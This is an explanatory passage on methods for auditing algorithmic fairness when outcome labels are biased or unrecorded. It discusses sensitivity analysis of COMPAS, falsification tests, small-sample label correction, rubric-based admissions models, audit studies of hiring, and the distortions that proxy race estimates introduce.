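A more accurate measure of need still doesn't show who will benefit from tutoring. A student failing six courses may need much more than tutoring, while one failing a single course might pass with a few hours of help. The district could learn something about who benefits by holding a lottery for places among students near the cutoff and comparing how many courses the winners and losers later fail. If the benefit was unrelated to the number of courses a student was failing, the district would need a different ideal target.

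A new label also brings new errors. Failed courses depend on which courses a student takes and who grades them, so a student who chooses easy classes may look fine. The label can become less accurate once people know about it. For instance, teachers may hesitate to pass a borderline student if a failing grade might get the student a tutor. Stress can affect reported pain, and patients may use the pain scale differently.

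Outsiders can rarely run either test, because most widely used algorithms are proprietary. The equal-score test requires each person's score, group and later need. The rival-label test doesn't require the vendor's scores, because the auditor trains new models, but it does require detailed predictors and both outcomes for the same people. Usually only the organization that uses the model can link these records, and it may not want to publish what it finds.

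## Auditing when the true outcome is never recorded

The tutoring district could check its referral model against failed courses and an outside test. A court has no comparable check for predictions of reoffending, because nobody records the crimes that police never hear about. Its auditor therefore has to make an assumption about the missing outcome, and what the audit can show depends heavily on that assumption.

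### How much label error would overturn a finding

In a sensitivity analysis, an auditor takes a finding based on the recorded label and works out how much label error would reverse it. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* does this for COMPAS, with the simplifying assumptions that every re-arrest reflects a real offense and that the records of Black defendants are complete. The only mislabeled people are then "hidden recidivists," White defendants who reoffended but were not arrested. Their share of all White defendants is α, which can also be interpreted as how much higher the rate of hidden reoffending is among White defendants than among Black defendants.

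In an invented group of 1,000 White defendants, the score flags 350 people. Police re-arrest 210 of them and 190 of the 650 it doesn't flag. Measured by re-arrest, the false positive rate is 23% and the false negative rate is 48%, about the same as COMPAS's for White defendants. If α is 0.12, another 120 of the 1,000 reoffended without being arrested, and the true error rates depend on how many of those 120 the score flagged.

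| Hidden recidivists whom the score flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Arrest records taken at face value) | 23% | 48% | 40% |
| None of the 120 | 29% | 60% | 40% |
| 63, the same share as among people re-arrested | 16% | 48% | 22% |
| All 120 | 4% | 37% | 6% |

The researchers chose 0.12 because it would make White defendants reoffend as often as Black defendants do in the records. The news organization ProPublica had reported in 2016 that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, and a common reply was that these gaps followed from different re-arrest rates. But equalizing the reoffending rates in this way can't narrow both gaps. The White false positive rate rises toward the Black rate only if the score flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists, and the White false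 negative rate falls toward the Black rate only if it flagged more than 52%. If it flagged between 23% and 52% of them, both gaps widen.

The result of a calibration test is even easier to overturn. With an α of 0.07, COMPAS might fail the test wherever the hidden recidivists were on the scale. When the researchers tested each score level separately, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to make it fail, if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. In the sentencing commission's data, where the score had failed, 1,001 hidden recidivists among 31,607 White offenders would make it pass, which would mean that 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest.

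These extreme cases show only that a finding could be wrong. The range can also be too wide to be useful. COMPAS has an AUROC of about 0.69 for White defendants, but with an α of 0.12 the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. The direction of the error is also an assumption. In the FBI data on violent incidents, police arrested Black offenders less often, so an auditor of a tool that predicts violence should also test the case where some reoffending by Black defendants goes unrecorded.

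Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, extended the method to combinations of problems. They describe the suspected errors in a causal diagram and limit their size, and software searches for the highest and lowest values the fairness measure could take. The only data required are each person's group, label and prediction. All 14 benchmark datasets they examined had wrong labels, missing people or outcomes influenced by the institution's own policies, and about 60% had all three. In a set of income records, mislabeling 5% of people and leaving out another 5% was enough to raise the worst-case gap in error rates to its maximum possible value.

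Demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that a model flags, was the most robust measure. It is robust because it ignores the outcome altogether, so it can't show whether the model flagged the right people. Comparisons of false discovery rates were the least robust.

Further assumptions narrow the range. If police catch the same share of reoffenders at every score, the people they arrest are typical of everyone who reoffended, and the recorded false negative rate is correct, as in the third row of the table. But nobody can check this assumption from the arrest data. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption creates a false sense of security, and they advise starting with as few as possible. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies related reasoning to missing outcomes to determine which combinations of accuracy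 and fairness any algorithm could achieve.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* estimates the amount of label error from the labels themselves, for models that outline things like skin lesions. The researchers train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and count the pixels where its confident predictions differ from the human annotator's labels. If these differences are more common in one group, and mostly in one direction, the annotators may have drawn that group's outlines too wide or too tight. But the model was trained on labels from the same annotators, so the differences may be its own errors, and the paper treats the estimates only as proxies for the true error.

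### Checking for a target the model shouldn't predict

Sometimes an auditor can't tell whether a score predicts the right thing but can check whether it predicts a wrong one. Coston's falsification test does this by comparing permissible proxies with an impermissible one. In the main example, a law school wants to admit students who will do well. First-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam are all reasonable stand-ins for doing well, while race and gender are impermissible. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

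1. Using one part of the data, convert the score into a calibrated probability for each outcome separately, including the probability that the applicant is White.
2. Using another part, calculate the loss for each person and each outcome. A common choice is log loss, −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability given to what turned out to be true.
3. Rank the outcomes for each person from the smallest loss to the largest. (With only one permissible proxy, subtract its loss from the impermissible one's instead.)
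4. Average the ranks for the impermissible outcome, and calculate how often chance would produce an average at least this poor if the outcomes were interchangeable.

If chance would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, the auditor concludes that the score predicts the permissible outcomes better than it predicts race. An auditor who tests several models or several impermissible outcomes has to use a stricter cutoff.

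Failing the test is inconclusive. The test limits how often a model passes when it predicts race at least as well as it predicts the permissible outcomes, but not how often a sound model fails. A failure may mean that the score tracks race, or that the data included too few people to tell.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicted first-year grades from admission-test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worst of the four outcomes for 45.7% of applicants and best for 2.4%. It failed for race, which it predicted best for 91%.

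The 91% is weaker evidence than it appears because 93% of the people in the data were White. After calibration, even a score that contains no information would give everyone a 93% chance of being White and about a 50% chance of above-median first-year grades. For a White applicant, the log loss would then be 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades, so race would seem better predicted. Calibrating each outcome doesn't remove this effect of unequal base rates. The effect may also explain why a second model, trained to hide race, failed too, although the correlation between its scores and race was only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the original.

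The AUROC doesn't depend on base rates in this way. It was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the original model's scores carried a lot of information about race. The AUROC is better evidence of this than the failed test.

In the COMPAS data, the test did not establish that the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts whether a defendant is under 25. Unequal base rates probably contributed here too, since far fewer defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested, and the AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.70. The result for race narrowly missed the cutoff, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

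Passing the test wouldn't have shown much either. A score can predict re-arrest better than race and still be a poor guide to offending, because the test doesn't check how well re-arrest, the permissible proxy, reflects offending. The data also leave out defendants whom judges detained. Coston recommends gathering more data after a failure and then reconsidering what the model is meant to predict. Adjusting the model until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test.

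### Correcting a label with a small sample

Some outcomes are unrecorded only because they are expensive to measure. Suppose a health system's records show diabetes in 10% of its patients in group B. It chooses 400 of them at random and tests their blood. According to the records, 9% of the 400 have diabetes, but the tests find it in 15%. The correction is

corrected estimate = label average for everyone + (true average in the sample − label average in the sample)

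which gives 10 + (15 − 9) = 16%. If the records missed 7% of the sampled patients and wrongly included 1%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Doing the same for group A would show whether the records understate diabetes more in one group than in the other. The correction applies to averages, so it doesn't reveal which untested patients have the disease.

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to decide when corrections of this kind are safe. The software organizes the checks into four levels.

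| Level | What the auditor checks | What may fix a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Whether the sample resembles the population | Giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents |
| Unit | Whether the label matches the true outcome for individuals | Recalibration, or a new label if this one ranks people badly |
| Estimate | Whether the label leads to the same average or conclusion | The small-sample correction |
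| Domain | Whether the relation between label and outcome holds in other places, periods or experiments | An adjustment based on earlier cases, or a wider margin of error |

A label can be too inaccurate for judging individuals but still useful for averages. Meta wanted to know how experiments affected unpaid bills, which take at least 60 days to show up, so a team used a model's early predictions instead. These were too noisy for individual customers, but they gave the right direction for an experiment's average effect in 23 of 27 comparisons. Meta now uses them to decide whether an effect is good or bad, but not to estimate its size. Darmon and colleagues prove that correcting a label that was already adequate makes the estimate less accurate, because it adds noise from the sample used for the correction.

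The most instructive case is one where the sample was unrepresentative. Meta wanted to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, mostly from a queue of accounts that someone or something had already flagged. They judged 31.9% of these to be scams. Reweighting the sample to resemble the whole platform cut the estimate to 3.0%. (Meta altered the published figures somewhat for confidentiality.)

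Applying the small-sample correction without reweighting lowered one label's estimate only from 13.9% to 10.7%, more than three times the reweighted estimate of 3.0%. The correction assumes that the label's errors are the same in the sample as everywhere else, but flagged accounts differ from other accounts. The reweighted estimate is also uncertain, because so few of the reviewed accounts resembled ordinary ones. After reweighting, the three candidate labels caught only 17 to 32% of scams, and the team rejected them all.

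A hospital would have the same problem if it relied on blood tests that doctors ordered for patients they suspected of having diabetes. Reweighting helps if the sample includes at least some people of every relevant kind. It can't correct for people who never come to the clinic, and if one group has more of them, the corrected comparison between groups will still be biased.

### When the labels are past judgments

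No objective test shows whether an applicant deserved admission. When past judgments are the only labels, replacing embeddings with expert-written criteria, as Isley and colleagues do, can limit what a model learns from biased reviewers. Their rubric for the master's program had 396 criteria.

Gender was much harder to predict from the rubric scores than from text embeddings with gender cues removed. The original embeddings predicted gender almost perfectly. Removing names, pronouns and similar cues before computing the embeddings lowered the AUROC to 0.813, compared with 0.617 for the rubric scores. The researchers then added increasing amounts of bias in favor of men to the labels and simulated admitting the top fifth of applicants. With the original embeddings, the share of women admitted eventually fell to almost zero. The rubric model consistently admitted classes that were the most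 balanced and had the highest original scores.

Adding the embeddings to the rubric model made it better at predicting the biased labels but worse at predicting the original scores, so a developer who had only the biased labels would have chosen the worse model. This follows from the rule Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derived for dropping a predictor. If the rubric already covers everything that matters for admission, whatever the embeddings add can only help predict the bias.

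The comparison favored the rubric, however, because the same program's staff helped write the criteria and produced the scores that the researchers treated as the truth. A rubric that captured the staff's mistaken ideas of merit would have done just as well. In another simulation, the added bias favored economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men. The rubric model still treated male and female versions of an application alike, but the quality of the class declined as the bias grew because the rubric included applicants' majors. Writing a good rubric also takes a lot of expert time, and the evidence so far comes from one program.

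Audit studies, like the one that varied the names on job applications, offer a different check. They assign the protected attribute to fictitious applicants at random, so fair employers would call back each group equally often. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier audit study in which economists sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

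Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks and tested a common fairness fix, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. The fix seemed to work when judged by the employers' actual decisions. One model, a random forest, slightly favored older applicants, with a false positive rate 3 percentage points higher for them.

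The researchers then repaired the test labels. They estimated how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback. They removed callbacks from the younger applicants whom youth seemed to have helped most and gave callbacks to the older applicants whom age seemed to have hurt most, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. Measured against the repaired labels, the same random forest favored younger applicants by about 4 points, and a neural network favored them by almost 10.

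Repairing the training labels in the same way reduced the random forest's gap to under 2 points. Part of that improvement may come from using the same method to choose which labels to change in both the training and the test data. The experiment establishes that the employers discriminated on average, but the method only estimates which applicants they wronged. The models also predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs below 0.6. The more secure result is that the apparent direction of a bias can reverse when an auditor stops treating the employers' decisions as correct.

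### When race is missing too

Everything so far assumes that the auditor knows each person's group. Many auditors have only an estimate based on names and addresses, like the one in the audit of personal loans. The standard method combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where members of that group live. If half the people with a surname are Black and half are White, and Black residents are four times as likely as White residents to live in a given area, someone there with that surname has an estimated 80% chance of being Black. The auditor often assigns people to their most likely group and treats these guesses as their actual races in a regression.

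In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested this on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose registration records include self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average car-insurance quote for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same zip code. The method, which here also used first names, classified 32% of Black voters as White, and 22% of the voters it classified as Black were White.

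Errors like these mix the groups together. By self-reported race, the average quote was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. The gap measured by classified race was larger. If the errors had been unrelated to prices within each racial group, the measured gap would have shrunk to $1.71, because the group classified as Black would have averaged $2.08 above the true White average and the group classified as White $0.37 above it.

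| Black–White gap in monthly quotes | Self-reported race | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Adjusted for age and gender | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Also adjusted for income, poverty and unemployment in the zip code | $1.74 | $2.27 |

The likely reason is that the method's errors depend on where people live. It tends to classify White people in mostly Black areas as Black, and Black people in mostly White areas as White. If quotes are higher in the Black areas, this moves people with high quotes into the Black group and people with low quotes into the White group, which widens the measured gap. Unadjusted gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters shrank slightly instead, so an auditor can't assume that estimated race always understates or overstates a disparity. Quotes in this dataset vary only with age, gender and zip code, so geographic errors probably matter more here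 than they would for prices that also reflect a driver's record.

The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) concludes that inferred demographics are valuable for assessing fairness despite such errors. That seems right for deciding where to look for discrimination, but Xin and colleagues would not treat inferred demographics as a definitive measure of it. They point to an alternative from UK government work, in which a trusted third party holds people's self-reported race and makes the comparison without sharing the data with the company.

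### Choosing a method

| Method | What it assumes | What it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | A limit on the label's errors, and sometimes their direction | Scores or predictions, labels and groups | Whether a finding survives errors of that size |
| Falsification test | The permissible proxies reflect the construct better than the impermissible one does | Scores and several outcomes for the same people | That the score predicts the permissible outcomes better |
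| Small-sample correction | The label's errors in the sample are typical of each group | A better measure for a representative sample | Corrected averages, with a margin of error |
| Rubric | Experts can list what matters, and their list is fair | Detailed files and experts' time | Nothing about past bias, though it can limit what a model learns from it |
| Audit study | Fictitious applicants stand in well for real ones | A field experiment | Average discrimination by the people who made the decisions |
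| Estimated race | Errors in race are unrelated to the outcome | Names and addresses | A rough indication of a gap, possibly too large or too small |

An organization that can measure the construct for a few hundred randomly chosen people in each group should usually do that first, because the other methods don't measure it. Auditors of court tools can't do this, but they can take a plausible range of arrest rates from surveys of victims and offenders, which have their own errors, and report whether their findings hold across that range.
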